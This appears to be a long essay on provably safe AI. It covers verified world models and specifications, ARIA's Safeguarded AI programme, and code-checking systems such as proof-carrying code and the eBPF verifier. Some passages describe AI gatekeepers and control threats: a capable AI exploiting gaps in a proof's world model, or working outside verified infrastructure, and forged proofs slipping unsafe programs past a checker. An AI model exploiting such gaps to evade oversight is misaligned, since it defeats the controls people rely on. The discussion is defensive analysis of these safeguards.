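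Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. People can write a modest fraction of their knowledge as code, while cats can't write any. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers two species and no networks. Human experts often can't explain their best judgements. As a network becomes more intelligent, the knowledge it can't express as code might grow faster than the knowledge it can.

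Missing specifications limit this plan too. Tegmark and Omohundro want people, with help from AI, to decide what the code must do. People can do that for a rocket's flight path. If somebody extracted a stop-sign detector as code, they could prove that it never crashes, but they would still have to test it on photographs to find out whether it recognises stop signs.

Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that a system may need to be about as intelligent as a person before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code. In that case, developers would have to build and run the kind of network they don't yet trust before they could replace it with code they trust. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI system read the first one's weights, but the published test of that approach used networks far smaller than any language model.

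## Proving that an AI system is safe in the physical world

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters. If an AI system chose the sequences, and engineers managed to turn that whole system into verified code, they still couldn't prove that the synthesiser would never make anything dangerous. Whether a molecule is dangerous depends on how it affects the human body, which the code doesn't describe.

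*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding the missing description of the world. The paper uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that pair an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It uses "safety" in the ordinary sense of avoiding harm, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's definition.

### World model, specification and verifier

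The world model is a mathematical description of what happens when the AI system produces a given output. Engineers can write one by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, or have a language model write it as a program that includes probabilities. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For example, the synthesiser's world model could include every sequence a customer might order, so nobody would have to predict their orders.

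The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for instance by limiting the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose such limits through collective deliberation. They warn that an easily measured substitute for harm can become unreliable once an AI system optimises for it. For example, if the synthesiser's rule were "nothing that resembles a known toxin", an AI system searching millions of candidates for a powerful drug might settle on a new kind of toxin.

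The verifier provides the evidence that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. It can check each output instead of the system that produced it, so the system can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Suppose, for example, that the synthesiser has a heated chamber that must never exceed 70 °C. In the world model, we assume that the heater raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees a second, that the temperature doesn't rise while the heater is off, and that the thermometer is wrong by at most 1 degree. Once a second, the controller turns the heater on if the reading is below 65 and off otherwise. The heater therefore runs only during seconds that begin with the true temperature below 66. A chamber that starts at or below 68 degrees never gets hotter than 68, so "at most 68 degrees" is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division routine.

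Suppose the thermometer develops a fault and reads 5 degrees too low. The heater can run when the chamber is just under 70 degrees and bring it to almost 72. The proof is still valid but no longer describes this machine. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and having a backup controller ready. A second thermometer would reveal this fault, and the synthesiser could stop. A car can't safely switch off its controller in traffic, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state.

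Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, levels 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
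| Safety specification, levels 0 to 7 | 2: ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier, levels 0 to 10 | 1: improvised tests | 8: tests with a known limit on how much they have missed | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

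They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. A system can mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors rigorously and its customers more loosely.

### Listed sequences and harmful ones

One possible specification for the synthesiser is that it makes nothing on a list of forbidden sequences:

for every order x and every listed sequence d, if d occurs in x, the controller never starts making x

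Engineers can prove this with the methods they use for other software. The proof needs a model of the controller's processor but no model of biology, because the rule compares strings of letters, regardless of what the molecules do to people.

A list of exact sequences can miss close variants. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 variants that differ from it by one letter, and the list may contain none of them. Engineers can extend the rule to every sequence within some number of changes from a listed one and still prove that the controller follows it. But the broader rule would block some harmless orders, and engineers can't list a dangerous sequence that nobody has discovered yet.

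A machine that does nothing would satisfy this property, as it would other safety properties. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also require the system in their DNA example to identify and accept sequences that could benefit human health.

A much broader specification is that the machine makes nothing harmful to humans. Verifying this would require modeling what each molecule does in the body, at what dose and in which people, and what the customer intends to do with it. Botulinum toxin is a licensed medicine in tiny doses but can kill in larger ones, so nobody can tell from its sequence alone whether an order for it will cause harm.

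Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both kinds of specification. They list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that don't require complex models. Their longer DNA example is more ambitious and calls for a world model that relates molecular structure to disease, and an AI system that can verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit.

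### A probability relative to a model

That limit is a probability, and so are many of the guarantees in this framework. Suppose engineers prove that the synthesiser is safe for n orders in their world model, and believe that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each order. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the real machine will then be safe throughout with a probability of at least

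(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, the bound is about 90% for 1,000 orders and 37% for 10,000. The machine may do better, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. To guarantee 99% for 10,000 orders, ε would have to be about one in a million.

The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof. If the engineers tested the model on about three million random orders and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in a million. But someone looking for a dangerous sequence doesn't order at random and may find inputs that the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues reject testing alone partly for this reason, and an ε that comes from tests has the same weakness.

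Tegmark and Omohundro, also co-authors of Dalrymple's, had made much stronger claims a year earlier. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. They write that provably safe infrastructure could stop this attack at every stage. AI systems would design only molecules that were provably safe for humans, and neither synthesisers nor drones would operate without a proof of safety. They add that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

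Proponents of provably safe AI argue that however intelligent an AI system is, it can't do what is provably impossible. That is true within the model of the world used in the proof, but a very capable system might exploit whatever the model leaves out, such as a faulty thermometer. A 99% guarantee also leaves a 1% chance of failure, which is too high if the failure is an epidemic. Proving that a system doesn't lie would also require a formal definition of honesty, which nobody has.

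Tegmark and Omohundro know that requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" are hard to formalise, and they recommend starting with easier ones. For example, they consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

### Symbols and the world

In response to both papers, Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs would probably face five limitations in the near term. The most basic is that proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in the world. At best, Dickson expected guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

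Fetzer had made the logical point in 1988, and Dickson adds examples from engineering. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to search the design of a landing system exhaustively for errors. Their proof didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Makers of self-driving cars have a strong financial incentive to prove that their cars won't crash, but none of them has such a proof.

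Omohundro replied that the relevant physics is already known. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity describe everything in ordinary experience, at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers rarely need to calculate at that level, because each branch of engineering has its own experimentally supported models and design rules. Omohundro added that people can design machines so that proofs about them are possible, as they do with software.

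Others in the discussion doubted that these models connect as neatly as Omohundro suggests. Engineers make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they usually take some of the numbers from experiments. Someone who knew quantum theory perfectly but had never seen water would struggle to predict how it freezes under high pressure. Engineers also build in large safety margins to cover effects they can't model.

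Omohundro's reply works for the heated chamber, where a few measured numbers are enough, and for many other machines. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory, using the kind of modelling they recommend, later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But that figure is an estimate, and Dickson would accept it as one without calling it a guarantee.

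### Simulating a body

Dickson next argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would, in Dickson's view, require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with about two billion atoms, and they chose an unusually simple cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Even if human cells were no harder to simulate, simulating one body for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work.

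One defender of guaranteed safe AI objected that Dickson had misread the proposals. The defender agreed that simulating a body would be hopeless, but said Dalrymple and colleagues had explicitly suggested proving narrower properties, such as that a synthesiser can't make certain pathogens.

This defends the list well, but not the more ambitious DNA example that Dickson quoted, which does require a model of disease. It also doesn't answer Dickson's point about Tegmark and Omohundro, who want designs to be provably safe for humans.

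Dickson exaggerates the need for simulation. Engineers don't simulate the atoms in a bridge, because a short formula for the strength of steel is enough. A similarly reliable shortcut for biology would make the problem much easier, but biologists don't have one that covers every possible molecule. They make estimates from animal experiments and comparisons with known viruses.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the defender's model has to be right about every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one that works. Someone could also discover that a virus is dangerous by releasing it, without any model of how it works.

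### The starting state

Even with perfect physical laws, predicting what will happen requires knowing the initial state of the world. Dickson thinks information about that state will be unavailable for most AI threats. In 2024 Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes, and one of the researchers thought a complete map was unlikely in the next few decades.

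Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose inferring these facts from data and allowing cautiously for what remains unknown. Dickson complains that they mention this only in a footnote, even though collecting such data can be the most expensive part of building a model.

A proof can cover a range of starting states. The proof about the heater covers every starting temperature up to 68 degrees, and an engineer can design a bridge for any load up to a maximum. Similarly, one could try to prove that a molecule is harmless to every human body in some large set. But people vary so much that this requirement can rule out almost every molecule. Peanut protein kills some people with allergies, so a synthesiser that made only molecules harmless to everyone couldn't make the DNA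 that encodes it. The specification would have to say how much harm to how many people is acceptable, which is a political decision.

### Help from AI

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do much of the work of proving safety. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would probably help prove theorems but saw little evidence that it would transform modelling and specification. Human-level AI might not be enough, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without coming close to the necessary models. Dickson therefore expected that only superintelligence, if anything, would help greatly against serious AI threats, and that it would come too late.

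For software, that prediction is already out of date. Tegmark and Omohundro, like Dalrymple and colleagues, want proofs to reduce several dangers, including insecure software. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used AI that falls short of superintelligence to write such proofs. AI has also begun to help with specification, as in the Signal project. Omohundro had correctly passed on forecasts that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate.

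Dickson's argument about modelling the physical world still stands. The proofs of 2026 were about programs and processors, which people designed and documented. An AI system can translate a processor's manual into Lean, and engineers can test the translation against the chip. No such manual exists for the human body, and to write one, researchers would need experiments that take as long as cells take to grow or patients to fall ill, however quickly an AI system can read the results. Even for software, the formal models that AI systems write often don't match the real program.

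### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will help rivals cooperate, because all parties can check a proof without trusting each other. Dickson points out that a buyer who checks a synthesiser's proof still doesn't know whether it describes the synthesiser on the bench. The manufacturer could have installed a different controller or hidden a second circuit that starts the machine. To find out, the buyer would need to see the full designs and take the machine apart. Giving outsiders that much access creates security problems. Dickson concludes that relying on proofs about physical systems will require intensive, continuous inspection.

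The best available reply is tamper-proof hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that detect interference and erase the machine's secret keys. A synthesiser without its keys couldn't identify itself to customers or regulators, so they would know something was wrong. This would reduce the need for repeated inspections, but somebody would still have to inspect the sensors or the factory that made them.

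A company can already use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular small network produced an answer, so Dickson overstates the problem in saying that users have no way of knowing whether a proof matches a chatbot they reach over the internet. But zero-knowledge proofs remain impractical for the largest models, and they can't show what is inside a physical machine.

### Secure against attack, harmless to others

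In his reply to Dickson's critique, Omohundro described the goal of making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which is narrower than the 2023 paper's goal. A programmer in the same discussion, who strongly favours proof-carrying code, explained why that goal is much easier than proving that a program does no harm.

To prove that a program is secure, its author needs a model of the program and of every input it might receive. The author knows the program's code, and "every input" is easy to express in logic. To prove that the program is harmless to others, the author also needs a model of everything it might affect.

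The programmer's example was version 5.1.32 of MySQL, a widely used database server. It could have an undiscovered bug that makes it lose data whenever a client creates a table, renames it and counts its rows within one second. Each of these requests is normal. An AI agent could send them by chance, or on purpose if it had found the bug. The agent's developers can't write a rule against this sequence, because they don't know it is dangerous.

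Developers cannot prove that an agent is harmless to every possible server unless the agent never sends requests, because for any request there could be a server that fails on receiving it. The proof therefore has to be about particular servers, and the developers would need the code of every server the agent might contact.

A better solution is to verify the server. If its developers prove that no sequence of requests can make it lose data, every client is harmless to it in that respect, whether a careful program or a hostile AI. This is a strong argument for Omohundro's narrower goal, which replaces a proof about everything an AI might do with separate proofs about the systems it could attack.

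The programmer expected biology to be much harder. A DNA molecule can affect a body in ways that nobody could guess from its parts, just as a series of harmless-looking requests can break a server. Engineers can repair the server and prove that the repair works, but nobody can rewrite the human immune system to meet a specification. For the synthesiser, people have to restrict the sender instead, which again means relying on the list despite its gaps.

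Secure infrastructure also wouldn't constrain an AI that worked outside it, for example in a hidden factory. Omohundro accepted that this problem is "potentially huge" and thought the danger would be greatest before all AI systems ran on proven infrastructure.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since 2024. Dalrymple set up the agency's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and was the programme's first director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

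The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced that nine UK teams would work on the applications. One project, SAGEflex, is about coordinating many small users and suppliers of electricity. Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that AI agents could do this at scale, but that companies won't adopt them without safety guarantees.

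ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025. It had set aside £18 million to train AI systems for this kind of work, and it moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications but allowed existing projects to run to their scheduled end. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that companies might not make the most dangerous systems openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers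 has become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In the autumn of 2026 it was still inviting proposals, offering each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. This change is consistent with the database example, because specifications are available for software and AI can write the proofs.

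Much of the programme's work so far is groundwork. The theory teams are working towards a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed at least seven of these teams' projects as closed by September 2026, with others still active. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. ARIA's description of this work includes no figures for how a real supply chain performed under a verified AI system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

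In the plan, Ammann accepts part of Dickson's critique, acknowledging that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. The plan also lists as unsolved the problem of convincing outsiders that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

The best working demonstration that Ammann cites is HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that predates the programme. Engineers put verified software, including seL4, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. This supports the claim that verified software can keep intruders out of a physical machine, but nobody had proved that the helicopter would fly safely.

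Researchers working on power grids have tried a more direct check on physical effects. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a neural network proposes an action without taking any account of safety limits. A separate "shield" simulates the action one step ahead and rejects it if

max ρ > 1

where ρ is the load on a power line as a fraction of its limit, and the maximum is over all lines. If the simulation predicts loads of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.02 on three lines, the shield rejects the action.

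This is a small example of a gatekeeper, but it checks only one step ahead. An action could keep every line within its limit now but leave the grid in a state where every possible next action overloads something. To rule that out, engineers would need an invariant, like the 68 degrees in the heated chamber. Here it would be a set of safe grid states, from each of which some available action leads to another state in the set. Ammann wants AI systems to search for mathematical objects of this kind, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The guarantee would still apply only to the simulated grid, so its value would depend on how closely the simulation matched the real one.

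## Systems that check code before they run it

The grid shield is still a research project, but computers have been rejecting programs that aren't proved safe, in a narrow sense of "safe", for decades. Web browsers check every WebAssembly program before running it, and Linux checks the small programs that people load into its kernel. Such systems are the working precedents for the proposal to put these checks in all powerful hardware. In some of them the program's author supplies the proof, and in others the receiving computer has to find it.

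### Code that arrives with its proof

An application can run faster if part of it runs inside the operating system's kernel, but a mistake there can corrupt the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a way for a kernel to accept such code from untrusted sources.

One of their examples is a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry has two words, a tag and a data word 8 bytes further on. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The process has four steps:

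1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for turning machine code into a verification condition, the rules of logic that a proof may use, and a precondition. Here the precondition is that register r0 holds the tag's address, that both words are readable, and that the data word is writable if the tag isn't zero.
2. The author writes the program, computes its verification condition, proves it, and sends the code and the proof together.
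3. The kernel computes the verification condition again from the code it received, working backwards through the instructions as Hoare's assignment rule does.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly this condition. If it does, the program runs at full speed with no further checks. Otherwise the kernel refuses it.

Necula and Lee's sample program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. It finds the data word at r0 + 8, then steps back 8 bytes to read the tag. The main part of its verification condition is:

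if the precondition is true, then r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable, and r0 + 8 is writable unless the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is 0

The proof must show that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. This is obvious for ordinary integers, but 64-bit sums can wrap round. The policy's rule for this step therefore applies only if r0 is between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, which the precondition guarantees. Bentley's proof of binary search had no rule to account for wrapping.

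Because the kernel recomputes the condition, an attacker can't get it to run unsafe code by altering the program in transit. The original proof will almost certainly fail to prove the new condition, and if it does prove it, the altered code is safe too. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee because it shows who sent a program but not whether the program is safe.

Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, which look at each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and to write only to the scratch memory. It also banned backward jumps, so each instruction runs at most once and every filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand for packets that use the network protocols IP, ARP and TCP:

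| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size, including the proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 milliseconds |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 milliseconds |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 milliseconds |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 milliseconds |

The usual method at the time was to interpret each filter and check its memory accesses as it ran, which was about ten times slower than running a filter whose proof had already been checked. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the measured network. The core of the checker was about five pages of C.

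Finding the proofs was harder than checking them. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds per filter once they had added enough facts about arithmetic. It couldn't find loop invariants, so they had to write one by hand for a 39-instruction routine containing a loop. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. In 1998 they presented a compiler that produced proofs along with the machine code, but only for a type-safe subset of C and for properties that its types already guaranteed.

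### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux originally took the opposite approach with eBPF, where the author sends only the program and the kernel's verifier has to find the proof itself by abstract interpretation. Rice's theorem guarantees that the verifier will refuse some safe programs.

According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier records whether the program has written to each register and each slot of temporary memory, and whether the contents are a number or a pointer to a particular kind of memory. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and which binary digits are known. If a program reads one byte, for instance, the value is between 0 and 255. Multiplying it by 14 gives a value between 0 and 3,570 whose last binary digit is 0. If the program then tests whether this value is greater than 8, the verifier uses a minimum of 9 on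 the branch where it is and a maximum of 8 on the other.

The verifier rejects a program that reads the first 14 bytes of a packet without checking that the packet is at least that long, even if every packet on the network is longer.

The Linux kernel's BPF verifier follows each path through a program, but skips a path if it has already accepted a more general state at the same point. It stops after exploring a million instructions. The kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* also lists limits of 512 bytes of stack memory and, for users without special privileges, 4,096 instructions per program. It says the only way to learn whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it.

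Linux's BPF verifier rejected all loops until 2019. It now accepts a loop if it can follow it to the end, but Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, explains that it explores loops one iteration at a time. A loop of 400 iterations inside another loop of 400, with ten instructions in the inner one, can take 1.6 million steps, which exceeds the limit of one million instructions. Zingerman proposes calculating the range of a loop's counter in advance, such as 0 to 999, and checking the loop body once for that whole range. In early tests, this at least halved the work for 89 of 382 complex programs. It also made the verifier reject 38 programs it had previously accepted, five of them because they now reached the instruction limit.

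Other refusals come from the weakness of intervals. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte block. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends at or before

u + (800 − u) = 800

and always fits. The verifier records only that the start and the length are each between 0 and 800. It concludes that the second record might end at byte 1,600, and refuses the program.

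### Proofs return to the kernel

An SMT solver could settle this case at once, but nobody wants to trust such a large program inside a kernel. *bpf*, a set of proposed changes to Linux (Sun, 2025), uses proof-carrying code instead. When the verifier can't prove a condition, the kernel sends that condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel. A solver there finds a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines in the kernel confirms it. With this help, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proof for the 800-byte block has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

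Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the new checker when they tried to formalise it. It accepted some kinds of proof step without checking them, including one of the 33 steps in the proof about the 800-byte block. Other steps used rules that hold for ordinary integers but not for machine numbers. With signed 8-bit numbers, for example, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, so a rule for comparing products can give the wrong answer. Cai and colleagues showed that forged proofs could exploit such mistakes to get unsafe programs past a safety check.

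Keel, their replacement for the old checker, is written in C and has a Lean proof that it accepts only valid refutations, never misuses memory, and runs in time proportional to the size of its input. Connecting the C code to its specification took about 65,000 lines of proof. On 1,588 program files, many from widely used projects, a kernel with Keel accepted the same 1,226 as a kernel with the old checker, and Keel checked the proofs 1.3 times as fast. But Keel's proof doesn't cover the rest of the verifier, which writes the condition Keel receives, so that code must still be trusted.

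Researchers have found errors there too, particularly in how the verifier calculates ranges. If it computes a range that is too narrow, it can accept a program that reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The rule for a correct calculation is simple to state. If the verifier combines the sets A and B into the set C for an operation such as multiplication, then

for every x in A and y in B, x × y is in C

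where × is the machine's multiplication, including any wrapping. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that extracts formulas from the verifier's C code and checks them against rules of this kind. Its developers ran it on 16 versions of the kernel. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) deals with multiplying numbers of which only some binary digits are known, and Linux adopted its authors' new method in version 6.18.

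These proofs cover parts of the verifier, and most known vulnerabilities lie outside it. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected flaws from kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public vulnerability records. The largest share were in the runtime, the kernel code that eBPF programs use while running. Fewer were in the verifier or in the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine code. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in verified distributed systems.

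*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes moving the whole search for a proof out of the kernel. Tools outside the kernel would supply an invariant for each loop, and the kernel would check it as in Hoare's division routine, except that the invariant must ensure that every memory access is safe rather than that the quotient is right. This check takes no longer for a loop that runs a million times than for one that runs ten times. Fink's prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far.

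### Checking types in Java and WebAssembly

A receiver can avoid most of this difficulty by checking less. Developers usually distribute Java programs as bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine. Before running bytecode from an untrusted source, a Java system checks that each instruction gets the type of data it expects. For example, it rejects a program that puts the number 5 on the stack and then uses it as the address of an object.

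Since 2006, Java compilers have been able to include a table listing the types of a program's values at the points where execution paths meet. The receiving computer then checks the table in one pass instead of working out the types itself. The table serves the same purpose as a loop invariant in proof-carrying code, and the compiler writes it, so programmers don't have to think about it.

Necula and Lee observed that these types can't express a rule such as "write only if the tag isn't zero". The types also can't show that a program stays within an array's bounds, so Java checks array positions while the program runs.

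WebAssembly, which browsers have supported since 2017, similarly enforces some rules before a program runs and others while it runs. Validation checks in a single pass that types match and that jumps go only to permitted places. Each program gets its own block of memory, and the browser prevents any access beyond the end of that block. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overflow one of its arrays and corrupt its own data, but it can't overwrite the browser's. It can also loop forever, since neither Java nor WebAssembly requires proof that programs finish.

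In 2018 Conrad Watt used Isabelle to prove that validated WebAssembly programs obey the language's type rules, and found several mistakes in the official specification in the process. The proof is about the language, so nobody has to repeat it for each new program.

### Languages in which every program finishes

In a 2004 paper on "total functional programming", David Turner argued for languages that cannot express an endless computation. A function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, as in this definition of the sum of a list:

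sum(empty list) = 0
sum(x followed by rest) = x + sum(rest)

A function that calls itself only on the rest of a list must eventually end, because the rest is always shorter than the list. A compiler that requires the input to shrink with each call would reject the Collatz loop, because the loop replaces an odd n with 3n + 1, which is larger.

One benefit is that ordinary algebra becomes valid for programs. If a language allows the definition f(n) = 1 + f(n), subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. Lean and Rocq restrict the functions that proofs can use for the same reason.

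Such a language is not Turing-complete, and programmers can't write an interpreter for it in the language itself. Turner also had to support software that should never stop, such as an operating system, so he allowed endless sequences of data as long as the program always produces the next item in finite time.

A guarantee that a program will finish doesn't limit how long it takes. Turner's restrictions still permit the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. The standard definition reaches that value by repeatedly adding 1, so a computer following it would eventually finish, but only after far too long to be practical.

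Bitcoin's language, Script, is far more restrictive. Each amount of bitcoin has a short script that sets the conditions for spending it, usually a signature matching a particular key. Thousands of computers run the script to check the payment, and a script that never finished would freeze them all. Script therefore has no loops or backward jumps, so a script's length limits how many instructions it can execute.

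Ethereum's designers wanted programs that could do more, so they kept a Turing-complete language and limited how much each program can run. Every instruction uses some "gas", which the person starting the program pays for in advance. Originally, an addition used 3 units and storing a new value permanently used 20,000. If a loop uses 50 units per round and the user has paid for 100,000, it can run for at most 2,000 rounds. When the gas runs out, the computer stops the program and undoes its changes, but the user doesn't get the money back. Gas is a form of the step limit from the discussion of the halting problem, and it works without anyone having to prove anything about the program.

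Neither method makes a program safe. Here is a program that always finishes:

```
delete "thesis.doc"
```

A program can destroy a file with a single instruction that runs once. If a Bitcoin script's only instruction is to return "true", anyone can take the money it controls. In 2016 an attacker withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The attacker paid the gas fees, and every step followed the rules of the language. The flaw was in the fund's own code, which sent money out before recording that it had done so.

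### Hardware that limits the damage

With memory protection, the processor instead stops a bad access when a program attempts it. Ordinary processors do this coarsely, by keeping programs out of each other's memory. CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, does it for each pointer. A CHERI pointer records which memory it can reach and what the program may do there. If a program tries to use a pointer to a 100-byte block to write a 101st byte, the processor stops it. A program can narrow a pointer's limits but not widen them, and a hidden mark on each valid pointer prevents programs from forging one.

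Unlike proof in advance, CHERI works on code that nobody has proved anything about. Developers can often recompile existing C programs for it with few changes, but the processor has to make the checks every time the program runs. When Necula and Lee measured the effect of run-time checks done in software, their proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters with memory checks inserted into the machine code.

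Stopping a program is also a poor outcome if the program controls an aircraft in flight, whereas a proof would have shown in advance that the bad access never happens. CHERI also can't prevent a mistaken deletion if the program has permission to delete the file.

The two approaches work well together. Arm built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello, and in 2022 researchers published an Isabelle proof that, roughly, code running on its instruction set can't gain access to memory beyond what its existing pointers allow. This single proof applies to every program that runs on the processor, provided that the chip matches its design.

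### Why these checks are practical

All systems that check code before running it verify only narrow properties. The eBPF verifier checks that a program uses memory correctly and finishes, but not that it does what it is meant to do. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug that the verifier misses. The paper's tool found 137 places in 115 programs where the code called a kernel function and never checked whether the call had failed.

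Each system is also built for a single environment that its designers control. The kernel's developers, for example, decide which functions an eBPF program may call and what each one requires. Even with this control, Fink considers it a central design problem to write a safety policy that covers all of those functions and stays current as the kernel changes.

Finally, programmers have to be willing to rewrite safe programs that the verifier refuses. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 refusals from public reports and the kernel's tests. In 191 of them, the program had a bug. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the compiler, the environment or the verifier caused the refusal. The sample shows why refusals happen but not how often, because most programmers fix their programs without reporting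 the refusal.

The verifier gives programmers little help, since 47% of the refusals returned only a general code for "invalid argument". The AI model GLM 5.2 repaired 28 of 75 refused programs on its first attempt when given the verifier's log, and 38 when given a clearer diagnosis of where the proof had failed. *VEP* (2025) instead lets programmers annotate their code with the facts that the proof needs.

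Programmers put up with this because eBPF programs are usually small and the benefit is large. The main alternative is to write a kernel module, which Linux doesn't verify and which can crash the whole machine.

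## What it would take to require a safety proof for all computation

Linux can check every eBPF program because its developers control the kernel, and programmers comply because the benefit is worth the effort. A rule for the world's computers would also have to bind people who gain nothing by complying, including some who want to break it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose such a rule for powerful machines, but one that covered every machine that can run a program would be much harder to write and enforce.

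### What the rule says

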